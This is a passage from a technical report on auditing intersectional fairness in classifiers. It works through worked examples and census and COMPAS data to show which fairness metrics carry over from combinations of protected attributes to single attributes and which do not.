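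Each outcome has a ratio of its largest rate to its smallest, and ε is the logarithm of the larger ratio. Subtracting the admission rates from 100% gives rejection rates of 6/87 = 6.9%, 36/270 = 13.3%, 71/263 = 27.0% and 25/80 = 31.25% for the four cells.

| Attributes | Ratio for admissions | Ratio for rejections | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race | 1.354 | 4.531 | ln 4.531 = 1.511 |
| Race | 1.225 | 2.379 | ln 2.379 = 0.8667 |
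| Gender | 1.059 | 1.262 | ln 1.262 = 0.2329 |

In every row, ε comes from the rejection rates because the university admits most of its applicants. Both single-attribute values of ε are below 1.511, as the theorem requires, even though the gender gap has reversed.

The reversal doesn't contradict the theorem because ε measures only the size of a gap, regardless of which gender is ahead. A guarantee for the cells therefore limits how far apart the two genders' overall admission rates can be, but the auditor needs the pooled counts to tell which gender the university admits at a higher rate.

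The result also depends on whether the auditor counts rejections. For admissions alone, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.94 for gender and 0.82 for race, so both pass the four-fifths rule, but the four cells fail it with a ratio of 0.74. If rejections count as well, gender also fails, because its ε of 0.2329 is just above the threshold of 0.2231.

### When the limit is tight and when it is loose

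The ε for a single attribute can be anywhere from 0 up to the ε for the cells. The two are equal if all the cells of one marginal group have the highest rate and all the cells of another have the lowest. For example, a firm that hires 40% of women and 60% of men, whatever their race, has an ε of ln 1.5 = 0.41 for race and gender together, and the same ε for gender alone. This example shows that the theorem's general limit cannot be smaller than ε.

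The marginal ε nearly reaches the limit if most members of each marginal group belong to its most extreme cell. Suppose 99% of the women in the hiring table were Black and 99% of the men were white, with the cell rates unchanged. The firm would hire 20.2% of women and 49.8% of men, and ε for gender would be 0.90, compared with 0.92 for the cells.

At the other extreme, high and low rates can cancel out, as in the past decisions in the bias amplification example, where ε was 0.69 for the cells but 0 for gender and 0 for race.

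Real data can come close to either extreme. Foulds and colleagues measured ε in 1994 census data on 32,561 people, where the outcome was whether a person's income exceeded $50,000. They recorded nationality as either American or other.

| Attributes | ε | Largest ratio between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0.219 | 1.2 |
| Race | 0.930 | 2.5 |
| Gender | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| Gender, nationality | 1.16 | 3.2 |
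| Race, nationality | 1.21 | 3.4 |
| Race, gender | 1.76 | 5.8 |
| Race, gender, nationality | 2.14 | 8.5 |

Dropping nationality from the pair of gender and nationality lowers ε only slightly, from 1.16 to 1.03. Dropping race from the pair of race and gender lowers it from 1.76 to 1.03, which cuts the largest ratio by more than half. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, ε is 1.3156 for race and gender together, 0.9255 for gender alone and 0.1003 for race alone, so the limit is very loose for race.

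The theorem holds for any table of counts, so these tables confirm that the researchers did the arithmetic correctly but aren't further evidence for it. An auditor can use the theorem to check software. If a program uses raw counts with no missing data, and ε rises when it drops an attribute, the code has a mistake.

### The weaker theorem of 2018

The first version of the paper, from 2018, guaranteed only 2ε for the smaller sets of attributes. Since ε is the logarithm of the permitted ratio, doubling it squares that ratio. When Foulds and colleagues first added the University X example, they could therefore conclude only that ε for gender was at most 3.022. That bound would allow the university to reject one gender up to 20.5 times as often as the other, compared with 4.53 times under the later theorem.

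The definition of differential fairness stayed the same, but the proof changed. The old proof compared every other cell with one reference cell. Each cell's rate is between e^(−ε) and e^ε times the reference rate, so one gender's average might be at the top of this range and the other's at the bottom. If the reference is the cell for race 1 and gender B, whose rejection rate is 13.3%, the range runs from 13.3/4.53 = 2.9% to 13.3 × 4.53 = 60.4%, and the top is 20.5 times the bottom.

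But cells at opposite ends of that range would differ by a factor of 20.5, and the definition allows at most 4.53. The later proof gets a tighter bound by comparing the largest and smallest cell rates directly. Foulds and colleagues had described 2ε as a worst case, but the later proof shows that it can occur only if ε is 0.

The correction affects how much of the guarantee is inherited. Under the old theorem, an auditor who wanted to guarantee an ε of at most 0.2231 for gender would have had to require about half that, 0.1116, for the cells. In 2018, Foulds and colleagues wrote that smaller sets of attributes would be protected "to a similar degree". The theorem in the later versions guarantees them the same degree of protection as the full set.

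### What an outcome reveals about a person

The definition takes its form from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result computed from a database. Differential privacy requires randomness in the computation. Differential fairness also counts the randomness in who applies, so a fixed cutoff on a test can satisfy it. Islam and colleagues describe both as cases of Pufferfish, a general framework in which one chooses the secrets to protect. For differential fairness, the secret is a person's full combination of protected attributes.

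Suppose someone learns only the outcome for an applicant and tries to guess the applicant's cell. By Bayes' rule,

P(sᵢ | y) / P(sⱼ | y) = [P(y | sᵢ) / P(y | sⱼ)] × [P(sᵢ) / P(sⱼ)].

The last factor is the odds between the two cells before the observer learned the outcome, and the preceding factor is the ratio that differential fairness limits. Learning the outcome therefore multiplies or divides the odds by at most e^ε. If ε is small, an observer who hears that someone received a loan learns little from this about whether that person is white and male.

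At University X, 80 applicants belong to race 2 and gender B, and 87 belong to race 1 and gender A, so the odds that an applicant is from the first group rather than the second are 80 to 87, or 0.92. The university rejected 25 applicants from the first group and 6 from the second. Learning that an applicant was rejected therefore raises the odds to 25 to 6, or 4.17, which is 4.53 times as high. The odds between the two genders start out even, and learning of a rejection changes them only to 77 to 61, or 1.26.

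Inheritance makes sense on this reading because gender is part of the full combination. If an outcome barely changes the odds between any two cells, it can't change the odds between two unions of cells much more. An outcome changes the odds between women and men by the ratio of their rates of that outcome, which the same theorem limits to a factor of e^ε.

This protection holds only if the observer's prior beliefs are in Θ and the observer learns nothing else about the person. Islam and colleagues assume that the data stay on a secure server, and note that the guarantee does not cover a judge who receives a risk score but also sees the defendant's information. Repeated decisions can reveal more than a single decision. If three decisions are independent within each cell, and each can change the odds by a factor of 1.25, together they can change them by a factor of 1.95.

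A value of ε that is good for privacy can be poor for fairness. Privacy researchers generally consider a guarantee strong if ε is below about 1. Foulds and colleagues compare this with randomized response, a method for asking sensitive yes-or-no questions in surveys. Each person flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, a second flip determines the answer. People whose true answer is yes say yes three quarters of the time, and the others say yes a quarter of the time, so ε is ln 3, about 1.10. That protects each person's privacy reasonably well, but a bank with the same ε could approve white men three times as often as white women.

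Foulds and colleagues also derive an economic guarantee: the average benefit that any two cells receive from the decisions differs by at most a factor of e^ε. Each attribute and subset inherits this limit because it inherits the limit on rates. The proof requires that no outcome have a negative value, although they describe the guarantee as holding for any utility function, meaning any way of assigning a value to each outcome. Suppose a firm hires 50% of one cell and 60% of another, which makes ε ln 1.25. If being hired is worth 1 and being rejected is worth 0, the average benefits are 0.5 and 0.6, which differ by a factor of 1.2, within the limit of 1.25. If being rejected is worth −1, the average benefits are 0 and 0.2, and no finite factor limits their ratio.

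## Which group statistics pass the guarantee on

The proof for differential fairness relies only on the fact that the hiring rate for women lies between the lowest and highest rates among the cells of women. The same proof works for any statistic that has this property, whether it measures hires, errors or the size of a loan. Most commonly used statistics have it, but some don't, including the usual measure of how well a model ranks people.

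### The betweenness condition

Write m(G) for the value of a statistic in a group G. The statistic satisfies betweenness if, for any two groups G and H with no members in common,

min(m(G), m(H)) ≤ m(G ∪ H) ≤ max(m(G), m(H)).

Every marginal group is a union of cells, so it can be built one cell at a time. At each step, the group's value stays within the range of the values of the cells added so far. So if the lowest cell value is L and the highest is U, every marginal value lies between L and U.

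Two marginal groups therefore differ by at most U − L. If the values are positive, the ratio of the smaller to the larger is at least L/U. No marginal group is farther from the population value than the farthest cell, because the point between L and U farthest from any fixed number is always L or U. If the cells satisfy a limit on any of these gaps, the marginal groups satisfy it too.

Under the definition of fairness that Himmelreich and colleagues call typical, each group's value of m must be within a set distance of the population's value. They let m be any measure of a model's performance. Whether an auditor can infer fairness for each attribute and subset from fairness for every combination depends on the choice of m.

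Betweenness is also necessary, at least for statistics that stay the same when one duplicates every member of a group. Suppose two groups have values of 0.5 and 0.6 but a combined value of 0.7. If these groups are the two cells of women, and both cells of men are copies of the group with 0.5, the cells differ by at most 0.1 but women and men differ by 0.2. If the combined value were 0.4 instead, using copies of the group with 0.6 for the men would also produce a difference of 0.2.

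The proof for distances also needs a fixed reference point. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) compares each group with everyone outside it, so the reference changes with the group. If the four cells are equal in size, the firm that hires 40% of women and 60% of men, whatever their race, hires 40% of Black women and 53.3% of everyone else, a gap of 13.3 points. The other three cells have gaps of the same size, but women and men differ by 20 points. A 15-point limit therefore holds for every cell and fails for women, even though the hiring rate itself satisfies betweenness. For such a rate, a group's gap equals its distance from the population rate divided by the share of people outside the group, and that share shrinks as cells merge. An auditor who uses this comparison has to list women as a separate group.

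### One total divided by another

Most statistics in fairness audits are ratios of two totals. Each person i adds a number aᵢ to the numerator and a number bᵢ to the denominator. For the hiring rate, aᵢ is 1 if the firm hires the person and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ is always 1. Suppose the totals are A₁ and B₁ in one cell and A₂ and B₂ in another. Then

(A₁ + A₂) / (B₁ + B₂) = [B₁ / (B₁ + B₂)] × (A₁ / B₁) + [B₂ / (B₁ + B₂)] × (A₂ / B₂).

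The factors in square brackets add up to 1, and neither is negative as long as no bᵢ is negative. The combined value is then a weighted average of the cell values, so betweenness holds. Each cell's weight is its share of the denominator, which can differ from its share of the people.

Suppose a model selects applicants for interviews, and the firm later learns which of them were qualified:

| | Black women | White women | All women |
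|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| Unqualified, selected | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Qualified, rejected | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 50 | 14 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 150 |

These counts give six common statistics:

| Statistic | Numerator / denominator | Black women | White women | All women | Weight of Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | selected / everyone | 30% | 60% | 40% | 67% |
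| True positive rate | qualified and selected / qualified | 50% | 80% | 62.9% | 57% |
| False positive rate | unqualified and selected / unqualified | 16.7% | 30% | 20% | 75% |
| Precision | qualified and selected / selected | 66.7% | 80% | 73.3% | 50% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions / everyone | 70% | 76% | 72% | 67% |
| F1 | 2 × qualified and selected / (selected + qualified) | 57.1% | 80% | 67.7% | 54% |

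Equal opportunity limits the gap in true positive rates, and equalized odds limits the gaps in both true and false positive rates. Both limits are inherited, so equalized odds is too. Predictive parity compares precision. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, can be written as a single ratio of counts. A woman who is both qualified and selected adds 2 to both the numerator and the denominator, and a woman who is only one of these adds 1 to the denominator.

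In *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019) call inheritance a "key desideratum" of any intersectional metric. They prove it for ratio limits on selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and equalized odds by repeating the argument of Foulds and colleagues. They also prove it for elift, which compares each cell's rate with the population rate, but that proof has a small gap. The definition limits how far a cell's rate can be above or below the population rate, while the proof mentions only the highest cell. In the hiring table from the start, the highest cell rate is 50% and the population rate is 35%, which gives an ε of ln(50/35) = 0.36. The lowest cell rate is 20%, which gives ln(35/20) = 0.56, so the definition requires an ε of 0.56. The theorem is still correct, because the lowest marginal rate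 can't be below the lowest cell rate.

Audits often report more figures than they need to find violations. *APFEx* (2025), which proposes a method for training fair models, defines the largest gaps in selection rates and true positive rates both across combinations of attributes and for each attribute separately. On the same data, the gap for a single attribute can't exceed the corresponding gap across combinations. Single-attribute gaps can still show which attribute accounts for most of the combined gap, but they can't reveal a violation that the combined gap missed.

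A cell with a denominator of zero drops out of the comparison, just as an empty cell does. The proof still holds, but the guarantee can become less useful. A firm that selects no Black women can still satisfy any limit on precision, because precision is undefined for them.

### Two rates with different denominators

*Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) gives a general training method for statistics that it calls linear or linear-fractional, including accuracy and the false discovery rate, which is 1 minus precision. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) works with a special case, ratios of linear combinations of a group's true and false positive rates. It lists false positive rates and equalized odds as linear, and predictive parity as linear-fractional. The distinction affects training, because linear-fractional statistics divide by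 a number that depends on the model, such as the number of people selected, rather than a fixed one, such as the number of qualified people, but it doesn't affect whether a statistic passes the guarantee on.

However, a statistic in this second class can still fail to pass the guarantee on. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which is the share of unqualified people whom the model rejects. Suppose a model selects everyone in one cell of women, where 90 of 100 are qualified, and nobody in the other, where 10 of 100 are. Balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%)/2 = 50% in the first cell and (0% + 100%)/2 = 50% in the second. Among all women, the model selects 90 of the 100 who are qualified and rejects 90 of the 100 who aren't, so balanced accuracy is 90%. If the model picks men by flipping a coin, balanced accuracy is about 50% in both cells of men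 and among men overall. Women and men therefore differ by about 40 points, even though all four cells have about the same balanced accuracy.

Both rates satisfy betweenness, but with different weights. The first cell scores 100% on the rate for qualified women and dominates it, because it makes up 90% of that group. It scores 0% on the rate for unqualified women but has little effect there, because it makes up only 10% of them. An auditor can avoid the problem by limiting the two rates separately, as equalized odds does.

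A guarantee for one statistic also doesn't carry over to another. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) trained a model on census data to be equally accurate for eight cells of race, sex and relationship status. The gaps in accuracy shrank almost to zero, but the gaps in selection rates barely improved, and some gaps in true positive rates got worse. The accuracy guarantee would carry over to women as a whole, but it would not show how often the model selects qualified women.

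### Statistics that are not averages

A statistic can satisfy betweenness without being a weighted average of the cell values. Suppose a bank lends three Black women $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000, and three white women $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000. The median loans are $20,000 and $40,000, and the median for all six women is $35,000. The cell medians and sizes aren't enough to calculate the combined median, but they do limit it. At least half of each cell borrowed $40,000 or less, so at least half of the six women did too, and the combined median can't be above $40,000. Similar reasoning shows that it can't be below $20,000.

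If a group's statistic lies between the lowest and highest values among its cells, it still does after any transformation that preserves or exactly reverses the order of values. The odds of being hired, p/(1 − p), rise with the hiring rate p, so a limit on the ratio between any two cells' odds also holds for any two groups made up of those cells. The same is true of limits on rejection rates or on the square root of an average squared error.

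### Calibration and average loss

A risk score is calibrated if outcomes match scores, so that 60% of people who score 0.6 turn out to be qualified. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, describe the groupwise version, which requires this at every score in every group. Morina and colleagues left calibration metrics for future work, but betweenness holds at any single score, because the share of people with that score who are qualified is one total divided by another. For example, if between 54% and 66% of the people who score 0.6 in every cell are qualified, the same is true of the women who score 0.6.

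The same argument applies to multicalibration, which requires calibration in every group from a chosen collection. A score that is exactly calibrated for each cell is also exactly calibrated for each marginal group. Gohar and Cheng's approximate version differs because it effectively multiplies each group's error by the group's size, as subgroup fairness does.

Foulds and colleagues consider definitions based on calibration or false positives weaker than their own from a civil rights perspective, because those definitions concern how reliable predictions are rather than who receives the benefits. They still accept such definitions where wrong predictions cause the harm, as when software misclassifies faces.

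Average loss is the simplest case. A loss is a penalty for each person based on how far the prediction was from the truth, and a group's average loss is its total penalty divided by the number of people in it. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) gives this decomposition for two common losses, the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) and log loss (which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily).

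### Ceilings and floors

Some guarantees limit each group's value without comparing groups. A rule that no cell's error rate may exceed 10% needs only the upper half of betweenness, which is that a combined value can't exceed the highest cell value. A floor, such as a minimum accuracy, needs only the lower half. All the averages above satisfy both. Gohar and Cheng describe training methods that minimize the loss of the worst-off group. If the groups are the cells, the worst cell's loss under such a method is also a ceiling on the loss for women, Black applicants and every other marginal group.

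Calibration error satisfies only the upper half. It takes the distance between the observed share and the score, ignores the sign, and averages over the scores. Suppose everyone has a score of 0.6, each cell has 50 members, and the following numbers are qualified:

| | Qualified | Share | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 33 of 50 | 66% | 6 points |
| White women | 27 of 50 | 54% | 6 points |
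| Black men | 33 of 50 | 66% | 6 points |
| White men | 33 of 50 | 66% | 6 points |
| All women | 60 of 100 | 60% | 0 |
| All men | 66 of 100 | 66% | 6 points |

The score is too low for Black women and too high for white women, so the errors cancel when the auditor combines the two groups. Noarov and Roth (2023) warn in *The Scope of Multicalibration* that the same thing can happen across the whole population, where a model can offset underestimates for one group with overestimates for everyone else. The error for a combined group can't exceed the average size of the errors in its cells, so a ceiling of 6 points on every cell also holds for women and for men. Equality between cells doesn't carry over in the same way, since all four cells here have errors of the same size but women and men don't.

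If every cell's variance, which measures how spread out its values are, is above some floor, so is the variance of any group that combines cells, but a ceiling doesn't carry over in the same way. Suppose a firm offers every Black woman $40,000, every white woman $60,000 and every man $50,000, and there are equally many Black and white women. The variance of the offers is zero in all four cells, but the offers to women have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of $10,000. This happens because the variance of a combined group equals the average of the cell variances plus the variance of the cell means, which is never negative. An auditor who wants to limit the variance of combined groups can limit the differences between cell means as well as the cell variances. If no two means differ by more than d, the variance of the means is at most d²/4, and the offers to women reach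 that limit with d equal to $20,000.

### Equal values that stay equal

Noarov and Roth also use variance as an example, but they were asking which statistics a model can predict in a calibrated way for many groups at once. In their version, which they credit to Jung and colleagues, half of the population always has an outcome of 0 and the other half always has an outcome of 1. Each half has zero variance, but the whole population has a variance of 0.25. Even a model that correctly predicts zero variance for each person is therefore wrong about the variance of all the people who receive that prediction, taken together.

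Their condition is that any two groups with the same value must keep that value when combined. Mathematicians say that such a statistic has convex level sets. For a statistic that changes continuously with the makeup of a group, this condition is equivalent to betweenness, even though it covers only groups that start out equal. Suppose again that groups with values of 0.5 and 0.6 have a combined value of 0.7. If we gradually mix the second group into the first until the mixture matches the combined group, the value goes from 0.5 to 0.7, so at some point it is 0.6. The mixture then has the same value as the second group, but adding more of the second group raises the value to 0.7, which violates the condition. So for such a statistic, if perfect parity across the cells always carries over to the marginal groups, every looser limit on the spread does too.

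Under mild technical conditions, these are also the statistics that Noarov and Roth, following earlier work, call elicitable. A statistic is elicitable if it is the best single guess under some penalty for being wrong. The mean, for example, minimizes the average squared error. If 0.6 is the best guess for each of two groups, it is also the best guess for both together, because the total penalty is the sum of the two groups' penalties. Medians and other quantiles are also elicitable. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) builds on the result to design faster prediction methods for elicitable statistics.

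Expected shortfall, the average of the worst losses, does not pass the guarantee on. An auditor might use it to check how a model treats the people it serves worst. Suppose the losses in one cell are 0, 0, 0 and 20, and in another they are 10, 10, 10 and 10. The worst half of each cell averages 10, but the worst half of the combined group is 20, 10, 10 and 10, which averages 12.5.

### Mutual information

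Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. If the outcome is independent of the full combination of protected attributes, every cell has the same rate, so zero mutual information is the same as statistical parity. In *InfoFair*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2021) train models to reduce the mutual information between the outcome and the combination. They note that parity for the full set of attributes gives parity for any subset, so someone who later cares only about gender doesn't need to retrain the model.

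Their lemma covers only exact parity, but the chain rule extends it to any limit. For hiring, gender and race, the rule is

I(gender, race; hired) = I(gender; hired) + I(race; hired | gender).

The last term is the extra information that race gives about the outcome once gender is known. It can't be negative, so the mutual information for gender alone never exceeds that for gender and race together. For the hiring table at the start, the equation is 0.060 = 0.039 + 0.021 bits. Race alone gives 0.055 bits, also below 0.060. Mutual information is a single number for the whole population, so no averaging argument is needed.

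Monnier and colleagues extend the approach to five definitions by substituting different quantities for the outcome. For equal accuracy, they use whether the prediction was correct, and for equal opportunity, the prediction among qualified people only. For equalized odds, they add the information among qualified people to the information among unqualified people, with a positive weight on each. The chain rule applies to all five, so fairness for every combination of attributes still guarantees fairness for each attribute and subset. They also suggest dividing by the uncertainty in the outcome to put different definitions on a similar scale. This preserves the guarantee because that uncertainty doesn't depend on which attributes the auditor lists.

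A limit on mutual information can be a weak guarantee for small groups. Suppose a firm hires nobody from a cell containing 1% of applicants, and half of everyone else. The gap in hiring rates is 50 points, but the mutual information is only about 0.010 bits. That is a sixth of the mutual information in the hiring table, where the largest gap is 30 points.

How an auditor combines the cells into one score can also determine which model looks fairer. Monnier and colleagues compared their method with an older one that targets the sum of the cells' distances from the population rate. At the strongest setting in their comparison, their model had lower mutual information than the older method's (0.0045 against 0.0054) but a higher sum (0.191 against 0.081).

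The sum of distances is inherited, because a marginal group is never farther from the population rate than its farthest cell, but the plain average of the distances is not. Suppose a firm has equally many women and men applying, 99% of the women are Black, and 99% of the men are white. It hires 40% of Black women, 60% of white men, and 50% of both white women and Black men. The population rate is 50%, so the four cells are 10, 10, 0 and 0 points away, an average of 5. Women and men are each 9.9 points away, so the average nearly doubles when the auditor groups people by sex alone.

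### Ranking accuracy

Many risk scores rank people, and officials decide later where to draw the line. The usual measure of such a ranking is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen qualified person has a higher score than a randomly chosen unqualified one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose each cell has one qualified and one unqualified applicant:

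| | Score of qualified applicant | Score of unqualified applicant | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| White women | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Black men | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 |
| White men | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 |

The model ranks applicants perfectly within each combination of race and gender, so its AUC is 1 for every combination. Among women, it misranks one of the four pairs of a qualified and an unqualified applicant, because the qualified Black woman scores below the unqualified white woman. The AUC is therefore 0.75 for women and 1 for men. Gohar and Cheng write that an auditor can compare the best and worst combinations on any performance measure, "like AUC". Here that comparison gives a ratio of 1, but the ratio between women and men is 0.75.

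Kallus and Zhou, and later Sudjianto and Liu, show that the AUC of a combined group is a weighted average over all pairs of cells, including pairs that take the qualified person from one cell and the unqualified person from another. The AUC within each cell leaves out these cross-cell comparisons, which is why the two can differ. In the example, each of the four pairs of women's cells has a weight of one quarter, and their values are 1, 1, 1 and 0.

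Combining groups can also raise the AUC. In an artificial example in *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025), a variable is useless in each half of a map, with AUCs of 0.48 and 0.51, but has an AUC of 0.67 on the whole map. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) simulated pairs of datasets with the same AUC. The combined AUC was too high when the model gave higher scores to the dataset with more cancers, because many cross-cell comparisons became easy, and too low when it gave higher scores to the dataset with fewer cancers.

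When ProPublica accused COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, of racial bias, the tool's developer replied partly that its AUC was similar for Black and white defendants. Kallus and Zhou trained their own score on the COMPAS data and found an AUC of 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, which slightly favors Black defendants. But across races, the score ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who committed a violent offense 60.4% of the time. With the races reversed, the figure was 81.3%.

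One repair is to bound the cross-cell values as well. If every value, within cells and between them, is at least 0.8, the AUC of every marginal group is too. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) notes the extreme case for two groups, where an overall AUC of 1 requires all the within-group and cross-group values to be 1. However, the number of values to check is the square of the number of cells, so ten yes-or-no attributes produce over a million.

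A simpler repair uses a variant that Kallus and Zhou call balanced xAUC, which compares the qualified people in each group with all the unqualified people in the population. Each qualified person has a fixed value, the share of unqualified people they outrank, and a group's value is the average over its qualified members. The qualified Black woman in the example outranks three of the four unqualified applicants, so her cell scores 0.75, and the other three cells score 1. Women as a whole score 0.875 and men score 1. The gap between women and men is 0.125, which does not exceed the 0.25 gap among the cells, as betweenness requires.

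The problem in this example also shows up in average loss. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.225 for Black women, 0.325 for white women and 0.05 for each cell of men. It is 0.275 for women as a whole.

### Results by definition

"Floor only" and "ceiling only" mean that just that kind of limit carries over from the cells.

| What the auditor limits | Inherited? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
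| Gap in selection rates (statistical parity, differential fairness) | Yes | Average over members |
| Gap in true positive rates (equal opportunity) | Yes | Average over qualified members |
| Gaps in true and false positive rates (equalized odds) | Yes | Each rate is an average, and each has its own limit |
| Gap in precision (predictive parity) | Yes | Average over selected members |
| Gap in accuracy, F1 or average loss | Yes | One total divided by another |
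| Gap in outcomes at a given score (calibration) | Yes | Average over members with that score |
| Gap in medians | Yes | The combined median lies between the cell medians |
| Highest error rate or lowest accuracy in any cell | Yes | Needs only one half of betweenness |
| Mutual information between outcome and attributes | Yes | Chain rule |
| Gap in balanced xAUC | Yes | Each qualified person's value stays fixed |
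| Gap between a group and everyone outside it | No | The reference point changes with the group |
| Gap in balanced accuracy | No | Its two rates weight the cells differently |
| Gap in AUC within each group | No | Combining cells adds cross-cell comparisons |
| Variance | Floor only | Differences between cell means add to it |
| Calibration error, ignoring sign | Ceiling only | Opposite errors cancel |

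## Definitions that discount small groups or allow exceptions

If every cell's hiring rate is within some distance of the population rate, so is the rate for women and for every other marginal group. Some definitions relax this limit for small groups, whose rates are hard to measure. Subgroup fairness gives a gap less weight when the group is small, while another definition allows gaps that affect only a small share of people. Under either definition, every cell can satisfy the requirement while a marginal group violates it.

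### Why subgroup fairness weights by size

In symbols, the subgroup fairness of Kearns and colleagues requires every group g in a chosen collection to satisfy

P(g) × |P(y) − P(y | g)| ≤ γ,

where y is a favorable outcome such as being hired. The collection can't include every conceivable group. The people a model misclassifies are also a group, for example, and any imperfect model treats them badly.

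The parameter γ sets both how small a group the auditor may ignore and how large a gap the auditor tolerates. If γ is 0.01, a group's rate can differ from the population rate by up to 2 percentage points if the group makes up half of the population, by up to 10 points if it makes up a tenth, and by any amount if it makes up 1%.

The reason for the weighting is statistical. Multiplying out the left side gives

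P(g) × |P(y) − P(y | g)| = |P(y and g) − P(y)P(g)|.

The weighted gap is how far the share of people who are both hired and in the group is from what it would be if hiring were independent of membership. It is calculated from the shares of the whole population who are hired, who are in the group, and who are both, so the auditor can use the whole dataset to estimate it. Suppose there are 10,000 records and the true hiring rate is 50% in every group. The measured rate for a cell of ten people is typically off by about 16 percentage points by chance. Multiplying by the cell's share of the records, 0.001, shrinks that error to 0.016 points. For 5,000 women, the typical error is 0.7 points, or 0.35 points after weighting. Kearns and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the measured weighted gaps are close to the true ones for every group in the collection at once. The amount of data needed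 depends on how complex the collection is, not on the size of its smallest group.

### Weighted gaps add up

Without the absolute value, the weighted gap is the number of extra or missing hires divided by the number of applicants. In the hiring table at the start of this report, the firm hired 35% of 1,000 applicants. At that rate it would have hired 140 of the 400 Black women, but it hired 80.

| | Hires at the population rate | Actual hires | Difference | Weighted gap |
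|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 140 | 80 | −60 | 0.060 |
| White women | 35 | 40 | +5 | 0.005 |
| Black men | 35 | 30 | −5 | 0.005 |
| White men | 140 | 200 | +60 | 0.060 |
| All women | 175 | 120 | −55 | 0.055 |
| All Black applicants | 175 | 110 | −65 | 0.065 |

When cells merge, their differences add. White women's 5 extra hires offset part of Black women's shortfall, so the weighted gap for women is smaller than the largest cell gap. Black women and Black men both have shortfalls, so the weighted gap for Black applicants is larger than the largest cell gap. A limit of 0.06 therefore holds for every cell but fails for race.

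If every cell is within γ, a marginal group made up of k cells is within kγ, and it can reach that bound. Suppose women belong to five cells, each with 10% of the population and a hiring rate 10 points below the population rate. Each cell scores 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, but women together are half of the population, so they score 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05.

With many attributes, a limit on each cell's score can become meaningless. Ten yes-or-no attributes that split the population evenly produce 1,024 cells. If a firm hires every man and no woman, each cell's hiring rate is 50 percentage points from the population rate, so each cell scores 0.5/1,024, or about 0.0005. Women as a whole score 0.25, the highest score possible.

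Kearns and colleagues also define a version for false positives, which weights each group's gap by the share of the population that is both in the group and truly negative (for example, defendants who don't reoffend). *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* notes that this is the original measure applied to the truly negative people, multiplied by their share of the population. These gaps therefore also add up, but the unweighted gap in false positive rates is inherited.

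Using a gentler weight, such as the square root of the group's share, wouldn't solve the problem. If two cells of equal size have the same gap in the same direction, merging them produces a group twice as large with that same gap. Any weight that rises with size therefore gives the merged group a higher score than either cell. A simple cutoff also fails. If an audit ignores groups with less than 5% of the population, and women are split across ten cells with 4% each, the audit ignores all ten cells even though women are 40% of the population. New York City's rule exempts small categories but avoids this problem because it also requires comparisons on single attributes.

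### The measure on two old datasets

Foulds and colleagues checked whether γ rises when they drop an attribute from the COMPAS data on reoffending and from the 1994 census data.

| Attributes | γ, COMPAS | γ, census |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | – | 0.0045 |
| Race | 0.0070 | 0.0128 |
| Gender | 0.0656 | 0.0434 |
| Gender, nationality | – | 0.0431 |
| Race, nationality | – | 0.0163 |
| Race, gender | 0.0604 | 0.0451 |
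| Race, gender, nationality | – | 0.0455 |

Dropping attributes raises γ in two of the 14 comparisons between a list of attributes and a shorter one, and lowers it in the other 12. On COMPAS, γ rises from 0.0604 for race and gender together to 0.0656 for gender alone. An auditor who checked only the combinations of race and gender against a limit of 0.062 would miss a violation between women and men. On the census data, γ rises from 0.0431 for gender and nationality together to 0.0434 for gender alone. The differential fairness parameter ε never rises in these comparisons.

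The rise on the census data is tiny, and both datasets are too old to show how current systems behave. The arithmetic already proves that γ can rise. The datasets illustrate this and show that a violation can occur without contrived numbers.

### Listing every group or dropping the weights

An auditor can keep subgroup fairness and add every marginal group to the list of groups. Then γ can't rise when the auditor drops an attribute, because dropping it only removes groups from the comparison.

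Foulds and colleagues object that listing all of these groups quickly becomes "computationally and statistically infeasible". The statistical objection is overstated for weighted gaps. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 10,000 records are enough to estimate the share of people who are both in a given cell and hired to within 2.3 percentage points, for all 1,024 cells at once and with 95% confidence. For all 59,048 cells and marginal groups, the margin is 2.7 points. Both margins are wide compared with the values of γ in the table, but adding the marginal groups accounts for only 0.4 points.

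The computational problem is more serious. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can audit every possible dataset for unfairness to any group defined by a combination of attribute values. They add that ordinary machine learning methods often work in practice, since finding a badly treated group is much like learning to predict the decisions from the protected attributes.

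The other remedy, dropping the weights, restores inheritance but loses their statistical guarantee. Foulds and colleagues prove a substitute guarantee that applies to one group at a time and requires enough records from each cell. They consider this realistic for two or three attributes, which usually give between 4 and 32 cells. But even with three attributes (gender, nationality and race), the smallest cell in the census data has five people, according to *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018).

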